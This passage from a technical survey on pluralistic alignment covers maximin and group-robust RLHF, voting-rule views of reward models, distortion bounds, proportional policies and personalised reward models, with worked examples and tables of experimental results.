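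$$\min_\pi \max_g\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ contains group $g$'s comparisons. Every group has a weight. When the algorithm draws a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by an exponential function of the loss and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence, and a further correction for group size stops large groups from dominating.

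This method also differs from MaxMin-RLHF in that the prompt names the group. The policy can give response 1 to group A and response 2 to group B, so the groups no longer compete for one response. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the policy that is best on average is then also best for the worst-off group. The weights can still help when the model is small, the data are scarce or one group is harder to learn, but they do not resolve a conflict between groups.

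Their synthetic experiments fit this account. When two groups differed only in size, the method was little better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. It had a clearer advantage when one group was also harder to learn, although a variant with a squared loss overfitted in some settings.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on human opinions by training Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five training runs, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in losses between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. So the worst-off group need not be the one with the least data. But the researchers treated each country's most popular answer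 as its preference, which removed minority opinions within countries from the training data.

### When the worst-off group has little data

MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model on that group's choices alone, so the group that most needs help may have the least reliable model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before its results came near the majority's.

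Their remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everybody's data. Group $u$'s reward parameters are

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where the columns of the matrix $B$ represent $K$ shared features, such as a taste for short answers, and $w_u$ contains the group's weights on them. The whole dataset determines $B$. A minority's own choices then have to determine only $K$ weights instead of a complete reward model. The policy step is still maximin, with a deduction for uncertainty in the estimated rewards.

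Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, the simulated majority mostly valued brevity and the minority mostly valued answers that asked guiding questions, though both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

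| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped small minorities in both tasks. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data for its own model and 16 shared features were too restrictive. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. The simulated groups were also designed to share a taste, which is the situation that suits feature sharing best.

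Mukherjee and colleagues' theory overstates the benefit of sharing across groups. It bounds the error in every group's reward by a quantity that shrinks as the whole dataset grows and does not depend on the group's own share of the data. This cannot hold in general, because the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons would be unknown however much data the others provided. Sharing reduces the number of ratings needed from a minority group, but not to zero.

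Gopinadh and colleagues use a simpler method, Preference-Aware RLHF, which separates the groups when learning the reward. In a controlled test, it raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. A group's accuracy cannot be below the overall figure by more than that gap, so the worst-served group must have reached at least 58.3%. Its accuracy was below 46.9% before, so the method did not narrow the gap by levelling down. The gain is less impressive because the original model did worse than guessing and the simulated choices contained no noise. The method also does not specify which policy to train when the separate reward models disagree.

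### Comparing one group's reward with another's

MaxMin-RLHF has to compare scores from different reward models to find the worst-off group. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't make these scores comparable, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged.

In the 80/20 example, if the developer centres each group's scores on zero, the maximin policy gives the two responses equally often. Adding the same number to both of B's scores changes the policy, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding 1 makes B appear better off and raises response 1's share to 73%. Adding 3 instead makes A the worst-off group under every possible policy, and with a KL weight of 0.2, A then gets its favourite more than 99.99% of the time.

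Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it by assuming that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. This makes the comparison well defined, but each group's zero point then depends on which features are chosen, and features chosen for prediction may be unrelated to welfare.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use a normalisation that removes the constants:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

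After this step, every group's own best policy has a value of zero once the KL penalty is included. The group with the lowest value is therefore the one with the largest alignment gap, and maximin training minimises that gap. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy is a weighted product of the groups' own policies,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. A developer who already has the separate policies only needs to find the weights, which takes no further reinforcement learning. The drawback is that all the policies must stay in memory to produce a response.

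The choice of zero point still matters after normalisation. Suppose a group C replaces B and prefers response 2 with a probability of only 0.6. Maximin with centred scores gives response 1 half the time, as it did for B. MPO gives response 1 83% of the time, because a nearly indifferent group loses less when it gets the response it doesn't prefer. That seems reasonable if C's members care little. If they care a great deal but their raters were careless, MPO gives their preference too little weight. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the comparisons alone.

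Wang and colleagues tested MPO on different objectives rather than different groups of people. They mixed policies trained to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and measured each mixture's win rate against the original model. With a KL weight of 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate across the three objectives was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF and 50.0% for a simple average of the models' parameters. With a weight of 0.1, the figures were 46.3%, 44.6% and 44.8%. MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made public reward models here, so some of the difference may come from the data. These results show that mixing policies can balance objectives with little compute, but they don't show that it serves minorities better.

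### Noisy groups and softer rules

Comparing losses instead of rewards avoids arbitrary constants but favours groups whose choices are hard to predict. Suppose one group's choices are at best 95% predictable and another's 75%. Even a perfect model has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.20 for the first group and 0.56 for the second. Worst-case training would therefore concentrate on the second group, even though its loss could fall no further, until the first group's loss also reached 0.56. The model would then give the first group's preferred responses a probability of only 58%. A developer can reduce this problem by subtracting from each group's loss the loss of a model trained for that group alone, though this baseline would be noisy for a small group.

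Small groups also make training slower and less certain. Ramesh and colleagues' bound on the training error implies that if the smaller of two groups supplies 1% of the data, the algorithm may need 50 times as many steps to reach the same guarantee as it would with equal groups. Mukherjee and colleagues find that identifying the worst-off group can take an amount of data proportional to $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly that group differs from the next worst-off. Halving $\Delta$ would require 16 times as much data, although choosing the wrong group may do little harm when the two are nearly tied.

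Several researchers respond by counting every group's results, not only the worst group's. Ramesh and colleagues suggest minimising a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst group's loss, but they leave the weight to the developer. *APPA* (2026) argues that training only on the lowest group reward discards all other groups' rewards at each step and may stall once the worst group improves. It gives every group some weight, and more to those with poor past results. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a similar adaptive rule gave the worst-off group better results than plain averaging, with at least comparable equality between groups.

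Another option is to maximise the population's welfare while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum, or floor, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* proposes. In the $p$ example from the discussion of fairness criteria, a floor of 0.3 for B would give $p = 0.7$ and an average welfare of 0.62, compared with 0.5 under maximin. The floor makes the trade-off explicit and limits how much the rest of the population gives up for a tiny group, but someone has to choose its level.

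### Known groups and inferred groups

All these methods need groups, and inferring them is harder with real raters than with GPT-4 playing opposite characters. *Position*, a 2026 paper on pluralistic alignment, argues that pooled comparisons, however many there are, cannot reveal both the sizes of conflicting groups and their preferences. MaxMin-RLHF partly avoids this problem by recording which choices came from the same rater, but many datasets lack that record or contain only a few choices per person.

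In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for collecting comparisons among three responses. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. If each rater compares only one pair, every pair splits 50:50, just as it would if everybody chose at random. If each rater ranks all three, only two of the six possible orders appear, which reveals the two groups.

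Disagreement may also have nothing to do with groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or arises because raters with no preference were forced to choose. In either case, expectation–maximisation will divide raters into as many groups as the developer requests. Letting raters mark ties would help separate indifference from conflict, and a developer can check inferred groups by testing whether they predict the same raters' later choices.

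### When to prefer maximin to parity

Maximin training is the better choice when a developer has to offer everyone the same policy and cares most about how well it serves the worst-off group. It suits cases where some groups are inherently harder to predict, since parity would then require worse predictions for the others. It works best with a few well-justified groups, each with enough raters to train a reward model and to test the result on new people. With a small minority, shared features are worth trying first. If that group's reward estimates are noisy, a floor is safer than a strict minimum.

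A parity constraint makes more sense when equality itself is required, for instance when a regulator sets a maximum gap in accuracy between ethnic groups. It can also use statistics such as accuracy or predicted probability, which have the same scale in every group. Neither method is enough for a developer who mainly wants to avoid making anyone worse off than under an existing model. A Pareto approach such as Zhao and colleagues' PAFO is closer to that aim.

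## Voting rules and group shares in the aggregation of preferences

Parity constraints and maximin training both start from a list of groups. Voting rules can combine conflicting preferences without such a list, and fitting an ordinary reward model already amounts to applying a voting rule.

### The Borda count inside a reward model

Under the Borda count, an election method from the eighteenth century, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by the same rule. After rescaling, the Borda count of a response $y$ is its average win rate against other responses,

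$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the rate at which raters choose $y$ over $y'$.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training raises a response's score while the response wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it in the opposite case. It settles when, for every response,

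$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = B(y).$$

The left side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every response its own score.

Suppose someone asks for feedback on a poem and the possible responses are blunt, tactful and vague. Of the raters, 60% rank them blunt, tactful, vague, and the other 40% rank them tactful, vague, blunt. The table shows how often each response wins.

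| Response | Against blunt | Against tactful | Against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the tactful response first, although 60% of raters like the blunt one best. The two scores differ by only about 0.3, but with a KL weight of 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equally often, the policy gives the tactful one about 95% of the time. The minority gets its favourite because the majority ranks the tactful response second, while the minority ranks the blunt one last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability over depth of support. Critics of the Borda count object that this preference rewards bland responses.

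A minority can't rely on this protection. Without the vague response, which everybody ranks below the tactful one, the blunt response wins 60 to 40. With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, which is why group B lost in the original 80/20 example. If the data contained four paraphrases of the blunt response, with raters evenly split between them, all four would also rank above the tactful one. Halpern and colleagues describe giving less weight to responses with many near-duplicates as a remedy, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

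Some developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice on each pair before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many other responses it beats. The blunt response beats both of the others, so it ranks first despite the minority's preference.

### How comparisons hide intensity

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. Moving a response up one place therefore counts the same whether the person is nearly indifferent or has a lot at stake. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less.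 This slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Suppose 60% of people value response *a* at 0.55 and response *b* at 0.45, while the other 40% value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. If everyone always chooses the response they value more, *a* wins 60 to 40, even though the average welfare is 0.67 from *b* and 0.33 from *a*. A population in which the majority cared intensely and the minority hardly at all would cast the same votes, so no method could determine from these votes which response is better on average.

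Inconsistent choices carry more information. Suppose a person with welfare function $u$ chooses *a* over *b* with probability

$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(a) - u(b))\big),$$

where $\kappa$, the inverse temperature, measures how consistently people choose what they value more. At $\kappa = 4$, members of the majority choose *a* only 60% of the time because they are nearly indifferent, while members of the minority choose *b* 98% of the time. Response *a* then wins only about 37% of the votes, and an ordinary reward model correctly ranks *b* first. As people become more consistent, this information disappears. Once $\kappa$ exceeds about 16, *a* wins again.

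This depends on people making more mistakes only when less is at stake. As with MPO, carelessness can look like indifference, which could make *b* the wrong choice. Asking for ratings instead would let a model estimate average welfare directly, but only if one person's 80 out of 100 means the same as another's. Even then, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

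Developers can also collect more data from each rater. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is, under certain conditions. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

A reward model can at least flag responses on which raters conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. When they combined the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF without labelling which was which, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% for the halves separately. The conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, but the method needs no record of who made each choice.

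### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average welfare can be lost because this information is missing. They assume that everyone's welfare from a response lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same $\kappa$. A method's distortion is the highest average welfare any policy could achieve divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half the average welfare that was possible.

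They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. To see why, let $\kappa$ be 4 and suppose that about 9% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 91% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.05. Each pair then splits almost exactly 50:50, so nothing in the data identifies the special response, even though its average welfare is about twice that of any other. The people who lose are a small group with a lot at stake.

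A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It does without scores and trains the policy

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The result is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy allowed by the same KL limit. That includes the policy with the highest average welfare, and a policy that wins half of its comparisons against the best one cannot be worse by a factor of more than $D(\kappa)$. The guarantee holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any selection of pairs for the raters.

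RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$ and grows at least in proportion to $\kappa$.

| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and one person in 1,000 values response *b* at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. The reference model almost never produces *c*, so under the KL limit the policy can effectively choose only between *a* and *b*. But *c* appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as either of them, so almost all the evidence about *a* and *b* comes from comparisons with *c*, which both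 nearly always lose. *b* loses slightly less often because of its few supporters, so it gets the higher score. The policy then gives people *b*, with an average welfare of 0.001, when *a* would have given them 0.1. In this case, the pooled reward model's errors favour a tiny minority over everyone else.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that this failure comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, not from RLHF itself. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Over a representative range of KL weights, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference model. If the two frequencies are equal for every response, the distortion is proportional to $\kappa$,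 as it is for Nash learning.

The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and say they leave the matched case open, while Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and also clip the rewards. The reply therefore applies best to developers who ask raters to compare responses drawn from the reference model. It is less reassuring for someone training on a public dataset such as PRISM, whose responses came from other models. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF in the matched case is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That claim is too strong if people choose consistently, because at $\kappa = 10$ even the best possible method guarantees only a fifth of the achievable welfare. These are worst cases, however, and a real population may lose much less.

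### What a good average leaves out

Distortion is the ratio of best to actual average welfare, and a perfect value of 1 would not protect a minority. In the $p$ example from the discussion of fairness criteria, the policy with the highest average welfare leaves group B with nothing, and Nash learning without a KL limit selects it. The compromise worth 0.7 to everybody would be far better for B, but it would raise distortion from 1 to 1.14.

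In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses. They then calculated how well different shared models would serve each person. Even the model with the highest average welfare left some people worse off than choosing between two responses at random, and so did RLHF.

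They then set a floor under each person's welfare and looked for the best average that respects it. The solution is to maximise

$$\sum_n (w_n + \lambda_n)\,U_n,$$

where $U_n$ is person $n$'s welfare, $w_n$ is that person's ordinary weight, and $\lambda_n$ is extra weight that is positive only for people whom the floor affects. Higher floors reduced average welfare, and most of that cost came from protecting a small number of people. A developer can set floors for groups in the same way. Both versions require a record of who made each choice, and both assume that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead looks for distortion guarantees within each group.

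### Estimating group shares without labels

If no response suits everybody, a policy could divide its responses in proportion to people's preferences. Pooled scores already do something similar. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that using a linear reward model's predicted probabilities directly to choose between two responses gives people the same expected welfare as picking a random rater for each prompt and copying that rater's choice. In the original 80/20 example, that would mean choosing response 1 in 74% of cases. Policy training with a small KL weight then removes these proportions.

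Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a method to preserve them. Let $w_i$ be the share of people who rank response $i$ first. They require a policy $\pi$ to satisfy four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in people's rankings never makes the policy give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everybody prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
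- **Population-proportional alignment:** every response gets at least a certain fraction of its supporters' share, so $\pi(y_i) \ge \alpha\,w_i$ for some $\alpha$ above zero. A value of 1 means exact proportionality.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** the probability that a group can obtain for its favourite by lying about its preferences has a limit that depends on the group's size.

RLHF and Nash learning without a KL penalty violate the last two conditions. Picking a random person and giving everyone that person's favourite response satisfies all four, but pooled comparisons do not show how many people rank each response first.

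Comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its supporters cannot outnumber the people who choose it in its worst contest. Kim and colleagues call this lowest win rate $u_i$ and set

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the poetry example, the lowest win rates are 60% for blunt, 40% for tactful and 0% for vague. They sum to 1, so the policy gives the blunt response 60% of the time and the tactful one 40%, matching people's first choices. In general, every response gets at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its supporters' share, and a developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. A group with share $w$ cannot secure more than $(1+w)/2$ for its favourite by lying. But with $M$ responses, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above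 $2/M$ for every population.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on simulated preferences about colours and about the expertise and style of answers. The win rate is measured against a randomly chosen film in the first test and against the original language model in the others. The ordinary method for the language model is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

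| Task | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: $\alpha$ | Ordinary: win rate | Ordinary: $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (RLHF) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Colours (DPO) | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Expertise (DPO) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Style (DPO) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

For films, every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share, well above the guarantee of about 26% implied by the average $u_i$, but the win rate was much lower. A developer can balance proportionality against win rate with a parameter that shifts probability towards responses with a high $u_i$. The language-model results are less convincing because the gain in proportionality was tiny for expertise, and because another language model had to classify the responses for both expertise and style.

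The method assumes that people never choose at random. In the original 80/20 example, it would give response 2 a share of 26%, although group B supplies only 20% of the comparisons, because it counts group A's occasional votes for response 2 as support. It would do the same for a population in which everyone preferred response 1 and chose it 74% of the time. Paraphrases also distort the shares. If the poetry data contained two equally popular versions of the blunt response, their combined probability would rise from 60% to 71%. The method also uses only first choices, so it can miss a good compromise, as other proportional lotteries can.

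### Which voting axioms a reward model can satisfy

Real reward models cannot give every response an independent score. Many theorists study a simpler case, the linear reward model, which describes each response by a list of features and calculates

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y),$$

where $\phi(y)$ contains the features and $\theta$ their weights. In practice, the features can come from a language model whose parameters stay fixed while the developer trains only the weights.

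Two axioms have received the most attention. Pareto optimality requires the model to score one response above another if every rater prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever majority preferences between pairs form a consistent ranking. When each response's score can vary independently, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. In the poetry example, majorities rank the blunt response first, the tactful one second and the vague one third, but the model ranks the tactful response first.

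In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that linear reward models can violate both axioms. Their result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof but say the result still holds once it is corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example like this one. A single rater gives feature 1 a weight of 0.5 and feature 2 a weight of 1. Response *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (0, 0) and *c* has (−0.1, 0.1), so the rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and prefers *c* to *b*. Suppose the model's weight vector must have length 1. Two of the three comparisons involve *a*, which differs from the others mainly in feature 1, so training puts nearly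 all the weight there. The model then scores *c* at about −0.09, below *b*, even though the only rater prefers *c*. With several raters, disagreement limits the weights without an explicit constraint, because large weights would make the model confidently wrong about at least one rater's preferences.

Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They construct a special set of responses for each model size, so the theorems do not show that large reward models often fail this way. The axiom also applies only when all voters agree, and large groups of raters seldom do. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A response that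 is worse than another on every principle should not get a higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under further assumptions, linear models satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons are chosen so that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The models can still violate majority consistency. Ge and colleagues had earlier changed the voting rule instead. Their rule fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, accepting a response only if some linear model could place it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms, but it relies on the assumption that a linear model could reproduce each rater's own ranking.

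Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's score and making the total correction as small as possible. The corrected scores always satisfy both axioms. But corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer can use only the linear part on new ones. A second version therefore also penalises pairs that the linear part ranks wrongly. The researchers tested this version on sets of 500 questions. For each question, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The linear part reversed 1.4% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley–Terry model. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%. These are errors on the preferences used for training, so they don't show which model would do better on new responses.

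These axioms do little for a minority. In the 80/20 example, majority consistency requires a model to rank response 1 first, as the pooled model already does, and Pareto optimality requires nothing because the groups disagree. Majority rule also conflicts with proportional shares. Kim and colleagues prove that a method that always chooses a response that wins a majority vote against every alternative cannot also guarantee every group a share for its favourite.

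## Building a personalised reward model and testing whom it serves

To personalise a reward model, a developer must learn what each user prefers, usually from a handful of choices. Most designs infer the rest using information from other users, which tends to help people with common tastes more than people with rare ones.

### The main designs

The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's own comparisons, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Other people's choices cannot distort the scores, so the model can serve someone with rare preferences as well as anyone else. But training a reward model typically takes thousands of comparisons, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and few people would answer that many questions.

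P-RLHF, the method of *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), trains one network for everybody and gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the network receives along with the prompt. Part of the embedding can come from a text about the user and the rest from the user's choices. In the version that Dong and colleagues tested, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, u) + (1-\alpha)\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, u_0)\big],$$

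where $u_0$ stands for a generic user. The first term fits the individual, and the second fits everybody's choices as if they came from one person. If all users had the same embedding, the method would be ordinary RLHF. A new user who provides no text has to make do with the generic embedding until the developer trains a new one.

Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids this extra training. The method comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, summarise it as

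$$z_u = Q(D_u), \qquad r_u(x,y) = R\big(e(x,y),\, z_u\big).$$

An encoder network $Q$ turns the user's past comparisons $D_u$ into a latent variable $z_u$ that summarises the user's preferences. A second network $R$ then scores the response from its embedding $e(x,y)$ and $z_u$. Training adds noise to $z_u$, which encourages sensible scores for users who weren't in the training data. A new user only has to make a few comparisons to get personalised scores.

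Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, use meta-learning, which means training a model to learn from examples. They show a small transformer some of a group's preferences and have it predict the rest. If $e_j$ is the embedding of example $j$ and $a_j$ is the group's preference, the objective is roughly

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_g \sum_{j>m} \log p_\theta\big(a_j \mid e_j,\, (e_1,a_1),\dots,(e_m,a_m)\big).$$

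After practising on several groups, the transformer can predict a new group's preferences from $m$ examples. The same procedure works for individuals.

The last design describes every response by a few shared features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_J$ and gives each user a weight for each feature:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

This applies the idea behind SharedRep-RLHF to individuals instead of groups. Training finds the features and the weights together. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the $J$ weights with an ordinary logistic regression.

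LoRe and PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, both work this way but allow different weights. In the 80/20 example, PReF needs only one feature, on which the two responses differ by 1, with a weight of 2.2 for group A and −2.2 for group B. LoRe requires weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, so it needs two features, one favouring each response. If training did not produce a feature favouring response 2, LoRe could not rank that response first for anybody. LoRe divides each user's total loss by the number of comparisons that user made, so prolific raters do not dominate, but a preference that few users share still has little influence on the features.

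Both methods also assume that a user's weights stay the same in every situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small, fixed set of principles oversimplifies preferences that vary between situations.

| Design | What a new user provides | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| One model per user | Thousands of comparisons | Trains a whole reward model |
| P-RLHF | A self-description or comparisons | Uses the text directly or trains an embedding |
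| VPL | A few comparisons | Runs the encoder |
| Group Preference Optimization | A few comparisons | Adds them to the transformer's input |
| LoRe and PReF | About 10 to 20 comparisons | Fits one weight per feature |

### How much a few answers reveal

Suppose every prompt has the same structure as the 80/20 example, and an ideal encoder is given the sizes of the two groups. Before a new user has answered anything, the encoder predicts that the user will choose response 1 with probability 0.74, the same as the pooled model. If the user then chooses response 1, the encoder assigns a 97% probability to the user belonging to A. If the user chooses response 2, it assigns only a 69% probability to the user belonging to B, and a second such choice raises this to 95%. If B made up 5% of users instead of 20%, the model would still rank response 1 first after one choice of response 2.

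The encoder's reasoning is correct in each case, but people with rare preferences have to answer more questions to get the same quality of service, and those who answer none get the majority's model.

Choosing the questions well reduces the burden. PReF asks about the pair of responses for which the user's choice is hardest to predict from the answers so far. It looks for the pair that maximises

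$$d^\top H^{-1} d, \qquad d = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2),$$

where the matrix $H$ records how much earlier answers have revealed about the weights in each direction. Fifteen questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. On simulated users, VPL did about as well as PReF after five answers, scoring 78% to PReF's 77%. After twenty answers, PReF had reached 85% and VPL only 80%.

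Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. The method estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons, between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised version of it, and the volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, particularly because the features came from simulated users, but rewriting a response to suit a typical person might also improve it. Giving some volunteers responses tailored to somebody else would show how much of the gain came from fitting the individual.

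The number of features is also a compromise. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features when each user gave 40 answers. Training uses a limited set of features to explain as many choices as possible, so it is likely to leave out tastes that few people share.

### Eight methods and one unusual user

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. The methods included an ordinary reward model, a separate model for each user, P-RLHF, VPL, Group Preference Optimization, a model given the user's ID in its prompt, and a language model given three of the user's most relevant past choices. The last column of the table shows how often the majority vote matched a user's own choice, as a range across users.

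| Dataset | Users | Comparisons | Pairs with any disagreement | Match with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated people | 53,000 | 100% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 human raters | 179,000 | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models | 333,000 | 87% | 33–93% |

The methods differed most, by up to 36%, where users disagreed most. P-RLHF was the most accurate on all three datasets, up to 6% ahead of the dedicated models, which came second. On TL;DR, where the raters mostly agreed, nearly all the methods performed alike. The language model that saw past choices performed close to chance. On P-SOUPS, Group Preference Optimization and the model with user IDs failed to learn the conflicting preferences, even with more data.

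The methods ranked differently for new users. With 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user in Personal-LLM, Group Preference Optimization performed nearly as well as dedicated models trained on the full data. Giving new users the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than giving them the ordinary one. So a method that works well for existing users may be a poor choice for new ones.

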